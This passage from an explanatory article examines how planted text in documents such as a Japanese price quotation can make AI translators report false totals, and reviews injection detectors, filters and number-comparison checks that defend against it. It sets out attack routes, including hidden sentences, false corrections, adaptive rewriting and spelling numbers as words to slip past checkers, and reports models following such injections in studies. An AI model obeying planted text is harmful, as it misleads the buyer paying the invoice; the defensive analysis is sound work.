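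Software can also produce a false figure without any planted text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, November 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but shows readers $1,000, because the cell's format divides the number by a thousand. Common extraction software ignores the format and passes 1,000,000 to the model. A search for planted instructions finds nothing, and the model accurately copies the figure it received.

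Li tested this file on four assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents. It misled all four assistants and three of the agents in at least nine of ten trials. Giving the model only the displayed number would sometimes be wrong, because accountants legitimately use the same format to show budgets in thousands, and the stored million is then the true amount. The tool would have to pass on both numbers and flag the difference.

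### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a foreign-language payload, a translation or summary, and a changed number, though several come close. Gibney changed an amount in a summary, but with an English payload. Theocharopoulos and colleagues used payloads in other languages, but to sway a model's judgement of a paper. The Google Translate failures that The Decoder described left no figure to compare.

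*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) includes a test of English-to-Spanish translation in which the source text contains an unrelated, inserted question. The scoring distinguishes models that omit the question, translate it or answer it. Like the tests at WMT 2024, it doesn't measure the accuracy of the figures.

The existing results can't be combined into an estimate for the Japanese quotation because the tests in several languages mostly used commands, and the tests of false values did not vary the language.

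A researcher could fill this gap by adapting Gibney's test, replacing his email with a varied set of Japanese quotations and asking for English summaries. The researcher would plant a command, a false update or a false rule in each of several languages, all designed to produce the same false total.

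## Screening documents for instructions in many languages

The buyer of the Japanese goods can't tell a planted sentence from a delivery term, but a detector that handles Japanese may be able to. A detector is a program that estimates whether a text contains a prompt injection. The translation tool can run one on the extracted text before passing it to the translating model. Unlike the checks for hidden text, a detector examines what the text means, so it can catch an injection in ordinary visible text.

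Real injections are often in a different language from the page around them. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 injected web pages, most of them with injections that a browser agent had encountered on real sites. In 24.4% of cases the injection shared no language with its page, usually because an English injection was on a page in another language. The true mix of languages may differ, because the researchers found candidates with an existing classifier and 25 search patterns, which may have missed injections in less common languages.

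### From passages to an alert

The software first cuts the document into passages, such as a few sentences or table rows, because the detector can miss one planted line in a long text. The passages should overlap so that a cut does not split the payload. The detector then scores each passage, for example from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the passage looks more like an injection. If any score passes a chosen threshold, the software flags the document.

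Recall is the share of attacked documents that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged every document would have 100% recall.

Detectors can score much worse on unfamiliar text than in their developers' own tests. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested PromptGuard, Meta's detector, on a new collection of English prompts. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean inputs. Reducing false alarms to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered recall to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same false-alarm rate on its own data.

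Cutting a document into passages also adds false alarms. If each clean passage has a 1% chance of triggering one, a clean quotation with 20 passages has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of triggering at least one. This assumes the passages are independent, which is only roughly true. Anyone comparing detectors needs to know whether a false-alarm rate applies to passages or to whole documents.

### How many alerts are real

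Suppose a company screens a million documents, of which 100 contain an injection and 999,900 are clean. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 9,999 of the clean documents. Even if it also caught all 100 attacks, only about one alert in 101 would be real.

The table repeats the calculation for the best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained, using the recall they measured at four false-alarm rates. The last column is the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are real.

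| False-alarm rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

A stricter threshold removes 95% of the false alarms but also loses half of the attacks, and more than nine alerts in ten are still false. The recall figures are probably slightly too high because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge they should have avoided.

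Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. An importer who receives 1,000 quotations a year would get about ten false alarms a year at the 1% setting, and could resolve each by emailing the supplier. A translation service that refused every flagged file would turn away about 105 honest customers for each attack it stopped. The figure of 105 also depends on the assumed attack rate, which nobody has measured for price quotations. If one document in 100 were attacked, about half of the alerts would be real.

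### Classifiers and models as judges

Developers train small classifiers, like the two detectors above, on labelled examples to output only a score. They can instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. The general model can use what it has learned about many languages, but it is slower and more expensive, and the payload can include text meant to change its answer.

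Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, compared 16 models with their own classifier, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an injection. The table gives results for pages in Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text similar to the output of extraction software. The recall figures are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

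| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their trained classifier | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 6.5% |

These false-alarm rates are all far too high for a service with a million documents. Claude Fable 5.1 also declined to answer for a quarter or more of the pages. Its false-alarm rate in Markdown was 8.5% on the pages it answered, but 20.4% if each refusal counts as an alert.

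The trained classifier cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection, and penalised it unless it scored the injected copy clearly higher, so it couldn't succeed by learning which topics or layouts were common among attacked pages. A developer could build a detector for quotations in the same way, by adding planted sentences to copies of real quotations. The classifier did best on HTML, where its false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

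These results provide little evidence about injections that insert false prices. About 96% of the injections in the collection use explicit wording, and only 3% aim at misinformation. The researchers also kept a page from a real site only if at least four of six votes by three language models identified an injection. The test therefore leaves out attacks that such models tend to miss, which makes the models look better at detecting injections than they are.

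The experiment shows why a separate check can help even when the same model does both the check and the task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of pages. A tool that acted on those flags would have stopped these attacks.

Tests with fixed attacks also understate what a persistent attacker can do. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues revised injections for up to 64 attempts, using feedback from the agent they were attacking. The original injections had succeeded on 4% of tasks at most. After revision, the success rate for attacks that needed to change the agent's answer was 41% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. Inserting a false total is also an attack that needs to change the answer, although someone who plants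 a sentence in a supplier's file may be unable to see the buyer's result and try again.

### Filters that delete the instruction

DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, deletes suspected instructions from a document and passes on the rest, instead of raising an alert and leaving a person to decide what to do with the file. The researchers took about 19,000 ordinary tasks, planted instructions in copies of them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce each document without the planted part. The filter receives the user's request, which helps it distinguish an attack from a command that belongs in the text. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack in one benchmark, but it did so by discarding every sentence that looked like an instruction, including the harmless ones.

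DataFilter cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. It also withstood attacks that people wrote specifically to get past it. But an automated search that tailored its attacks to the filter and kept revising them succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a defence.

DataFilter could damage a quotation because it is a language model that writes the document out again token by token. Early versions invented new text after a deletion. Wang and colleagues adjusted the training to prevent this, but their tests measure whether the protected model can still do its tasks, not whether every digit survives. They also tested PromptArmor, which asks a language model to identify the injection and then uses ordinary software to cut it out, leaving the remaining digits unchanged. In their tests, attacks succeeded on average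 5.9% of the time against PromptArmor and 2.2% against DataFilter.

A filter that deletes instructions from a document should list every passage it removes. A price quotation may legitimately tell the buyer to pay within 30 days or return a signed copy, and a manual consists largely of commands. If the filter silently deletes one of these instructions, the buyer gets an incomplete translation without knowing it. When the filter removes a real payload, the list also shows the buyer that someone tampered with the file.

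### Comparison with known attacks

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A multilingual embedding model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, even when they are in different languages, so a detector can compare a Thai sentence with a list of known English attacks. The embedding model outputs only numbers, so it cannot carry out an instruction in the text.

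Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built such a detector from 13,811 English attack prompts in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. It scores each new prompt by its cosine similarity to the nearest attack prompt, meaning how closely the lists of numbers representing the two prompts point in the same direction. They machine-translated four English test collections into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation systems. The table gives recall for their main embedding model at a false-alarm rate of no more than 1%.

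| Test collection | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injections from the same source as the list | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Other prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Varied unsafe content (Aegis 2.0) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered recall by 4 to 13 points in the second collection, so the detector kept much of its ability in other languages. Recall differed far more between collections, even in English. Alanova and colleagues conclude that the method works reliably on templated attacks and poorly on varied ones. However, they also describe the first collection as templated, and the detector caught only about a quarter of its attacks.

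A longer list of known attacks can catch more attacks, but it also gives harmless prompts more chances to resemble one. At a looser threshold on the first collection, using the whole list instead of a quarter of it raised English recall from 94.8% to 98.1% and false alarms from 63% to 80%. A planted sentence with a false price would probably be closer in meaning to other sentences about prices than to anything on the list.

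### Training in many languages or translating first

Developers can train a detector on examples in each language it has to cover. Most collections of attacks are in English, so developers usually have to create examples in other languages by machine translation. For jailbreaks, *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) uses back-translation to turn English prompts into multilingual training examples, and trains the detector to recognise the same intention across languages. Developers still have to test the detector in each language, because a translated attack may be less effective or carry traces of the translation software.

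The other approach is to translate everything into English and use an English detector. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 100 languages, then combines a classifier, a comparison with known prompts and a third model that judges intent. Alanova and colleagues cite earlier research on toxic comments in which translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers, especially for languages with little training text.

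With this approach, however, the translating model processes the payload before the detector does. A general language model used for translation may obey the planted sentence and omit it from the English version. The detector then finds no injection and passes the file. Hasan and colleagues treat their translation engine as trusted, so their design does not address this risk.

A dedicated translation system is safer here. The tool could use one to make a rough English copy only for the detector, so clumsy wording would not matter. Translating one sentence at a time would stop a payload from affecting other lines and make an omission easy to spot. The detector should also examine the original text, because a system set to translate from Japanese may garble an English payload, and even a good translation can turn a blunt order into a vague statement.

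Sentra-Guard's reported scores don't show which approach is better for documents. The scores are for prompts that users type to obtain harmful content, and Hasan and colleagues claim a detection rate of 99.96% in one place and 99.996% in another. They also cut each prompt to 64 tokens, so a payload near the end of a quotation would never reach the classifier unless the software first divided the document into very short passages.

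### Indirect injections in English and Bangla

In *MIPIAD* (May 2026), Muhtadi and Tazwar tested detectors on indirect injections in English and Bangla. They started with English attack templates from BIPIA, an existing benchmark, and five kinds of document: emails, tables, question-answering texts, abstracts and code. They translated both into Bangla with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system from Meta. Inserting attacks at the start, middle or end of the documents gave them about 1.43 million samples. They used different kinds of attack for training and testing.

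The detector has two parts. One is a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to classify passages of up to 256 tokens. The other, TF-IDF, counts short character sequences regardless of meaning and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. The combined score is a weighted average of the two, with the weight chosen on separate validation data.

The results table uses F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. The paper does not give the false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

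| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 97.9% | 82.2% | 0.894 | 53% |
| Character sequences alone (best version) | 64.9% | 94.3% | 0.769 | 10% |
| Both combined | 89.2% | 95.1% | 0.921 | 11% |
| English-only model that flagged everything | 100% | 71.4% | 0.833 | 100% |

The combined detector's F1 of 0.921 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test samples contained attacks and flagging every sample would score 0.833. Muhtadi and Tazwar describe the mix as about ten attacks per clean sample, but their scores fit a ratio of five to two. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack, the combined detector would raise almost 1,300 false alarms for every attack it caught.

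The detector's F1 differed by about five points between English and Bangla, compared with seven for the language model alone. Muhtadi and Tazwar also used the detector to protect seven models, adding a security notice to the prompt whenever it flagged a document. The average attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. The effect may be modest partly because a model that gets the notice still receives the payload.

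The translated templates limit what these results show. Character sequences alone were enough to catch almost two-thirds of the attacks, which suggests that the templates share recognisable phrases. A payload written by a Bangla speaker might contain none of these phrases. Clumsy Bangla alone would not reveal an attack, because the clean documents were machine-translated too. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that the scores may not carry over to natural attacks. The payload and document in each sample are also in the same language, so the study does not test cases such as a Thai sentence in a Japanese quotation.

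### Guard models for typed requests

Many multilingual guards check for harmful requests that users type, such as a request for help with a crime. A high score at detecting such requests is weak evidence that a guard would catch an instruction to change a total, because that instruction contains nothing forbidden.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 guards, including their own, in September 2026. One test measured recall on 4,417 prompt injections in English and Russian versions. The table gives five of the results, with false-alarm rates from a separate set of ordinary Russian requests.

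| Guard | Recall, English | Recall, Russian | False alarms, Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 88% | 99.9% | 2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 90% | 90.9% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 83% | 90.4% | 3% |
| SingGuard-2B | 76% | 74.2% | 1% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 66% | 52.9% | 7% |

Ten of the 15 guards had higher recall in Russian than in English in this test, contrary to the common assumption that guards always weaken outside English. The three Llama Guard models had lower recall in Russian. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's near-perfect Russian result needs caution because at least 27.1% of the Russian injections overlap with the guard's training data. Its false-alarm rate also rose to 26% on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

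These injections arrive as the user's message. Oblakov and colleagues exclude instructions in retrieved documents that the guard never receives. A translation tool that screened only the buyer's request would miss such instructions in a quotation, so it would also have to send every passage of the quotation to the guard. The reported false-alarm rates may not hold for those passages, because a line from a price list looks very different from a typed request.

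### A false price and an honest correction

All these detectors depend in some way on the payload looking like an attack. Wang and colleagues designed DataFilter on the assumption that injections contain commands. A short statement such as "the total is now nine million" contains no command, so a classifier trained on commands is unlikely to give it a high score. This fits the results for task tampering, where filters removed commands far more often than false values.

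Developers could train a detector to flag corrections too, but genuine quotations also contain lines like "this quotation replaces the earlier one". Suppose one quotation in 50 contains an honest note of this kind and one in 10,000 contains a forged one. A detector that caught every correction would flag about 200 honest notes for each forgery. Better training could not fully separate them, because the wording can be identical.

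Software can still use such notes if it doesn't treat them as attacks. It could show the buyer every passage that changes a price, date or quantity, with a translation of that passage alone, and suggest that he confirm the change with the supplier through a contact he already has. He should not use a phone number or address from the file, since whoever added the note could have added those too.

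## Comparing the numbers in the output with those in the source

Comparing the figures makes it unnecessary to judge from the wording whether a correction is forged. The visible Japanese quotation gives a total of ¥7,000,000, so a faithful English version must give the same total, whatever else the file contains. A program with fixed rules can check this. It only looks for numbers, so it can't follow instructions in a planted sentence. If the sentence said to report nine million, the program would record 9,000,000 and discard most of the words.

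The method grew out of tests of translation systems. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, put random numbers into template sentences, had several systems translate them, and used software to check whether each number was translated correctly. They proposed running the same comparison on everyday translations but did not try it. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *SALTED*, wrote programs that find wrong numbers, units and currencies in a translation without a correct version to compare it with.

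### Two collections of numbers

The program goes through the source and records each quantity with its unit and its position, such as the page and the table row. It does the same with the output. Call the quantities from the source S and those from the output T. Subtracting one collection from the other gives two lists:

- T − S contains the unsupported quantities, which are in the output but not in the source.
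- S − T contains the missing quantities, which are in the source but not in the output.

In a translation, both lists should be empty. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so S − T will almost always contain something, and only T − S should be empty. This makes summaries harder to check, because the program would find nothing wrong if a summary of the quotation left out the total.

For a translation, the program should also count how many times each number appears. An injection might change the total in the English version to ¥3,400,000, the price of the first line. A program that ignored repeats would find nothing unsupported, because that figure is already in S. Counting would show that it appears once in the source and twice in the output. Counting doesn't help with a summary, which can reasonably mention the same figure twice, so this false total would pass.

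Some strings of digits, such as part numbers, phone numbers and invoice numbers, are not quantities and have to match character by character, because a leading zero matters and an added comma would be an error. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, warn that a model may mistake an employee number for an amount and insert separators. The program should ignore page numbers, since the translation may be longer or shorter than the source.

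### Writing every number in the same way

Number normalisation converts different ways of writing the same quantity to one value and unit so that the program can compare them. Without it, the program would often report mismatches between Japanese and English text even when the translation was perfect.

| In the source | After normalisation | What a simple search for digits finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
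| 700万円 | 7,000,000 yen | 700 |
| 1億2,000万円 | 120,000,000 yen | 1 and 2,000 |
| ₹1.5 crore | 15,000,000 rupees | 1.5 |
| ₹12,34,567 | 1,234,567 rupees | Depends on how it treats the commas |
| 3.400,50 € | 3,400.50 euros | 3.4 and 50 |
| ৪৫০ (Bengali digits) | 450 | Possibly nothing |
| 叁佰陆拾壹元 (Chinese financial numerals) | 361 yuan | Nothing |
| 令和8年10月7日 | 7 October 2026 | 8, 10 and 7 |

Japanese and Chinese have a new unit for every four digits, so the next unit after 万 (ten thousand) is 億 (a hundred million). India uses the lakh (100,000) and the crore (10,000,000) and places commas to match, so a lakh is written 1,00,000. The German word "Billion" can mislead because it looks like the English "billion" but means a trillion.

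Decimal and thousands separators cause errors that are easy to overlook. English uses a comma for thousands and a point for decimals, and German does the reverse. Kaye (2026) points out in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* that misreading the point in 123.456 changes the value by a factor of a thousand. If a number contains both marks, the last one is the decimal mark, and a mark that appears more than once separates thousands. A single mark followed by three digits could be either, so the program has to rely on the language of the text.

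A program that accepts both readings of an unclear number misses real errors. One of Wang and colleagues' German sentences gave a flight time of 85,619 hours, meaning a little under 86. All three systems they tested copied the number unchanged into English, where it means more than 85,000.

Dates have the same problem. The date 3/7/2026 is 3 July in Britain and 7 March in the United States. Kaye's scoring software accepted both readings, which is reasonable for a test of translation into English but risky when checking a delivery date. The program also needs rules for other calendars, such as the Japanese one in the table, which counts years from the start of an emperor's reign.

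Digits in other scripts are easier to compare, because Unicode records the value of each one. Still, *Mind the Gap... or Not?* found no standard way to extract numerical answers from models' replies in different languages. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared numbers to look for mistakes in a benchmark translated into several languages, and found two kinds of false alarm. One came from Bengali digits in the Bengali text. The other came from Japanese fractions, such as 4分の3 (three-quarters, written with the 4 first), which were extracted as separate numbers.

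The program should compare currency amounts without converting them. The sign ¥ can mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan, and many countries use the dollar sign. If the rest of the document doesn't show which currency is meant, the program should flag the amount.

Developers have to test all these rules on real translations. Raunak and colleagues checked a sample of 100 alarms from the first version of their program for units and found that only 72 were real errors. Some false alarms came from idioms such as "missed by a mile", which a good German translation expresses without mentioning miles. Requiring a number before the unit raised the share of real errors to 94%, and correcting the list of accepted translations raised it to 100%. The narrower program missed some genuine errors, which Raunak and colleagues accepted because they wanted every alarm to be trustworthy. A buyer about to pay an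 invoice might prefer a few more false alarms if the program then missed fewer errors.

### The check on the quotation

The Japanese quotation contains ten quantities: two unit counts, two unit prices, two line totals, the installation fee, the overall total, the deposit and its percentage. Nine have the same digits in Japanese and English. The exception is the overall total, which the supplier wrote as 700万円.

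| English version | Normalised? | Unsupported (T − S) | Missing (S − T) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | No | 7,000,000 | 700 |
| Correct | Yes | None | None |
| Attacked | Yes | ¥9,000,000 | ¥7,000,000 |

Before normalisation, the program raises a false alarm on a correct translation. Normalisation multiplies the 700 in 700万円 by 10,000 to get ¥7,000,000, which matches the figure in the translation. In the attacked version, ¥9,000,000 has no match in the source and ¥7,000,000 has no match in the output. Because the program stored each figure's position, it can show the buyer the two total rows side by side with 700万円 highlighted, so he can see that something is wrong without reading Japanese.

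### Adding up the figures

A second check needs only the English version. The quotation's figures depend on one another, so the program can recalculate them:

- 40 × ¥85,000 = ¥3,400,000
- 12 × ¥250,000 = ¥3,000,000
- ¥3,400,000 + ¥3,000,000 + ¥600,000 = ¥7,000,000
- 30% of ¥7,000,000 = ¥2,100,000

The false total of ¥9,000,000 fails two arithmetic checks. The items add up to only ¥7,000,000, and a 30% deposit on ¥9,000,000 would be ¥2,700,000, not the ¥2,100,000 shown. Documents that have not been tampered with can also fail these checks, for example because a discount is on another page or the supplier rounded the tax separately on each line.

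A false item of ¥2,000,000 would make the sums work again if the deposit also rose to ¥2,700,000. The recalculation would then pass, but the comparison with the source would flag all three new amounts. *LAVA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing financial documents, reports a similar error with no attacker involved, in which the system invented a value to make the arithmetic match the stated total. Of the two checks, only the recalculation can show whether the supplier made a mistake in the original.

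It's safer to leave this arithmetic to code. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, FAITH, in which leading 2025 models correctly answered 95.6% of simple look-up questions about financial documents but almost none that required calculations with several variables. Newer models are probably better, but a program can add three amounts without error and without reading the surrounding sentences.

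*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) combines models and code to check scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each list numerical statements worth checking and quote the exact number with at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program keeps the statements on which the two lists agree. Fixed functions then do the arithmetic for eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table row adds up to its printed total.

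This design handles prose better than search patterns would. But a planted sentence could still affect the two models, for instance by making both leave a number off their lists. For a quotation with a simple table, code can also do the extraction.

### Rounded, converted and calculated figures

A good summary may contain figures that are not in the source. It might round the cost of the order to about ¥7 million, convert the price to dollars, or add the two lines of equipment together. If the program flagged all of these as errors, people would soon stop reading its alerts, but if it accepted any figure close to one in the source, an attacker could make small changes without being detected.

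*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes separate matching rules. One requires an exact match, another rounds both numbers to the same precision before comparing them, and another recognises scale words such as "thousand". PCN allows a looser match only if the text contains a word such as "about". Under these rules, "¥3.4 million" matches ¥3,400,000 exactly, and "about ¥9 million" doesn't match ¥7,000,000 under any sensible tolerance. Even a 1% tolerance would let an attacker add ¥70,000 to the total, so amounts that someone will pay should match exactly.

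Unit conversions need a separate rule. Raunak and colleagues count a change from 10 miles to 16 kilometres as an error, because they don't trust translation systems to convert units reliably. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from test questions translated into Danish. In one, 2 miles became 3 kilometres, which is roughly right but changes the answer to a maths problem. In another, a 200-acre plot became 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. A program that compared numbers without their units would miss this second error, because 200 appears in both texts.

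The program can calculate fixed conversions, such as miles to kilometres, and then apply the rounding rule. Exchange rates change, so the program should take them from a source the buyer trusts. A rate given in the document could be part of the attack, like the false one that misled Claude in ShiftMag's test. The output should show the original amount next to the converted one.

Calculated figures are the hardest to check. A summary might correctly state that the equipment costs ¥6,400,000, the sum of the first two lines. The program could look for two source figures that add up to this amount, but many pairs of figures have no meaningful sum. For example, the quotation's total and deposit add up to ¥9,100,000. An attacker who chose that as the false total, instead of ¥9,000,000, would get past a program that accepted any sum of two source figures. A report with 200 figures has 19,900 such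 pairs, so false figures would often match one of their sums by accident.

A stricter program would accept a calculated figure only if the output states the calculation, and would show the buyer which source figures the calculation used. He could then see that adding a deposit to a total makes no sense. The program should list any other figure that is not in the source as unsupported, even though some will be harmless.

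### Correct numbers in the wrong place

The numbers can match even when the meaning has changed. Suppose the English version swaps two amounts, giving ¥2,100,000 for installation and ¥600,000 for the deposit. Both figures are in the source and appear as often as they should, so T − S and S − T are empty. The recalculation catches this swap because the items no longer add up to the total, but it wouldn't catch two product names exchanged between lines, since every sum would still be correct.

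Even without an attack, a system can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. In the second failure that *LAVA* describes, a document had no start date, and the system used the payment date instead. Tang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence about a company with revenue above $100 billion and a net profit of $50 million. Of the systems they showed, only Google Translate got every amount right, but it left out "net profit", so the $50 million appears to describe revenue.

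Changing the words around a number can matter as much as changing the number. "Up to 30 days" and "30 days" contain the same number, as do "includes ¥600,000 for installation" and "does not include ¥600,000 for installation". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, only one of which is an incorrect number, percentage or date. Others include attributing a fact to the wrong company, dropping a "not" and omitting a qualification.

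Tests confirm that a plain comparison misses these errors. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested checkers on 1,500 pairs of scientific sentences and short summaries. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for two of the error types.

| Checker | Value wrong by a factor of ten or more | Value attached to the wrong thing, reversed comparison or smaller change |
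| --- | --- | --- |
| Six ready-made neural fact-checkers | 0 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Code comparing quantities and units | 0.71 | 0 |
| Code that also checks comparison words and labels | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A change from seven million to nine million is less than tenfold, so under Zhang's categories it belongs in the last column. A program that only looked for misplaced zeros would miss it, so a check on prices has to test for equality. The two large models did far better than the code, but they read the whole text, so a planted sentence could influence them. Zhang's pairs are all in English, and language models wrote the summaries and assigned the labels.

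Matching each figure by its row or label catches many of these errors. The program stores "deposit, ¥2,100,000" instead of the amount alone. In a table, it can pair the fourth row of the source with the fourth row of the output if the translation keeps the layout. It can also use a short dictionary of common labels, such as 合計 for "total" and 消費税 for "consumption tax". After the swap described above, the deposit would be ¥2,100,000 in the source and ¥600,000 in the output, and the program would flag both rows.

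Prose is harder, because Japanese and English order the parts of a sentence differently, and a figure may be some way from the word it belongs to. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) matches figures to their subjects in American tax guidance. The program uses 120 search patterns to find what each figure refers to, such as the standard deduction, and 16 more for details such as filing status. If a sentence doesn't contain a recognised subject, the program takes it from a neighbouring sentence. It linked 2,200 of 2,205 figures in official tax publications to a subject.

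That result shows only that the program found a subject for each figure, not that the subject was correct. Patil also reports that the program detected all 430 attacks that changed an amount in these publications, but the attacks altered figures that the program had already extracted and linked. In a separate test, it often missed amounts written as words, as "$15.5K" or as a percentage of the previous year's figure. Its patterns are in English and specific to tax, so Japanese quotations would need new ones.

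The same test illustrates why the comparison has to use the numbers themselves. Patil changed a deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 and found that embeddings of the two passages had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. Embeddings mostly record what a passage is about, and both passages are about the same deduction.

The program can look for a few qualifiers next to each number, such as the Japanese 以下 ("or less"), 未満 ("less than"), 約 ("about") and 税別 ("excluding tax"). If the source has one of these and the output has no equivalent, the program flags the figure. A dropped "not" elsewhere in the sentence is much harder to catch this way, so the buyer needs someone who reads Japanese to check important terms.

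### Why the source must be the visible text

The comparison is only as reliable as S. If the program builds S from the extracted text, a hidden sentence that names the false total adds ¥9,000,000 to S. The attacked output then contains no unsupported figure, so a summary would pass, because the program checks only T − S for summaries. A translation would still fail if ¥7,000,000 is missing from the English version, but an attacker could avoid that by making the translation mention the true amount elsewhere, for instance as an earlier price.

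If the program builds S from the visible text, which it can get by running OCR on an image of the page, the hidden sentence adds no numbers to S, so the false total is unsupported in both a summary and a translation. In Forcepoint's email test, a comparison with the text the model received would have missed the false EUR 46,200, but a comparison with the email the recipient saw would have caught it.

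Building S only from visible text doesn't help when the payload is visible. If the sentence about nine million is in ordinary type below the delivery terms, S contains ¥9,000,000 either way. Matching by row helps here, because the figure belongs to a sentence in the terms in the source but to the total in the output. The program can also show the buyer where it found the match, which would at least draw his attention to the odd sentence.

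Suppose a false rule in the source adds ¥2,000,000 in extra charges to ¥7,000,000, and the output gives the total as ¥9,000,000. The program flags that total as unsupported unless it accepts calculated figures. If it does, it accepts the false total because the two amounts add up to it. This is another reason to show the buyer every calculation.

The attacker can also try to hide the false total from the program by instructing the model, in the payload, to write it in words. A program that recognises only digits would then leave it out of T. In a translation, the program would still flag the missing ¥7,000,000, but a summary would pass. The program therefore needs to recognise number words in the output language, which for the buyer is only English.

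### How often numbers go wrong without an attack

Wang and colleagues tested two commercial services and research systems on translation between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali. These are the shares of numbers that were translated exactly right from Chinese to English.

| Type of number | Service A | Service B | Research system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole numbers in digits | 94% | 78% | 90% |
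| Decimals | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Number words | 82% | 78% | 57% |
| Numbers with separators | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The services made mistakes even when copying plain digits. One turned 1,000,009 infections a day into 100,009 in Chinese. Another translation changed the price of a watch, written in financial numerals, from 361 yuan to 301. From English to Nepali, service A got only 18% of whole numbers right. The researchers chose difficult numbers on purpose, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for an ordinary document.

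Raunak and colleagues translated 100,000 ordinary English sentences into German with three commercial services. Their programs found 318 errors in Google's translations, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's, including omitted text and invented content as well as wrong numbers. Many of the sentences contained no numbers, and the programs were designed to skip doubtful cases, so the true rate of number errors in documents full of figures is probably higher.

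Both studies were done before people used large language models for everyday translation. Tang and colleagues, at Huawei's translation centre, tested nine language and translation models in January 2025 on ten types of number taken from business texts. The models did worst on large units such as 万, 亿, million and billion. The table gives error rates for six of the models.

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
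| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 42.2% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 39.3% | 88.9% |

The paper's summary gives an error rate of up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, which lies between the two figures in its detailed results. The larger Llama model did better when translating into Chinese but worse when translating into English, so size alone is a poor guide to performance. The Chinese-to-English test had only 197 large units, so a difference of two or three percentage points means little.

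Kaye's test from August 2026 covers translation between English and German by five small models that run on an ordinary computer. The best, Qwen3-4B, scored 92.2% on numbers when translating into German and 87.9% into English. The weakest scored 22.0% and 30.4%. Each number earned one point for its value and one for its local format, so we can't tell from the scores how many values were wrong. Dates were harder, and Qwen3-4B scored only 64.1% on them when translating into English.

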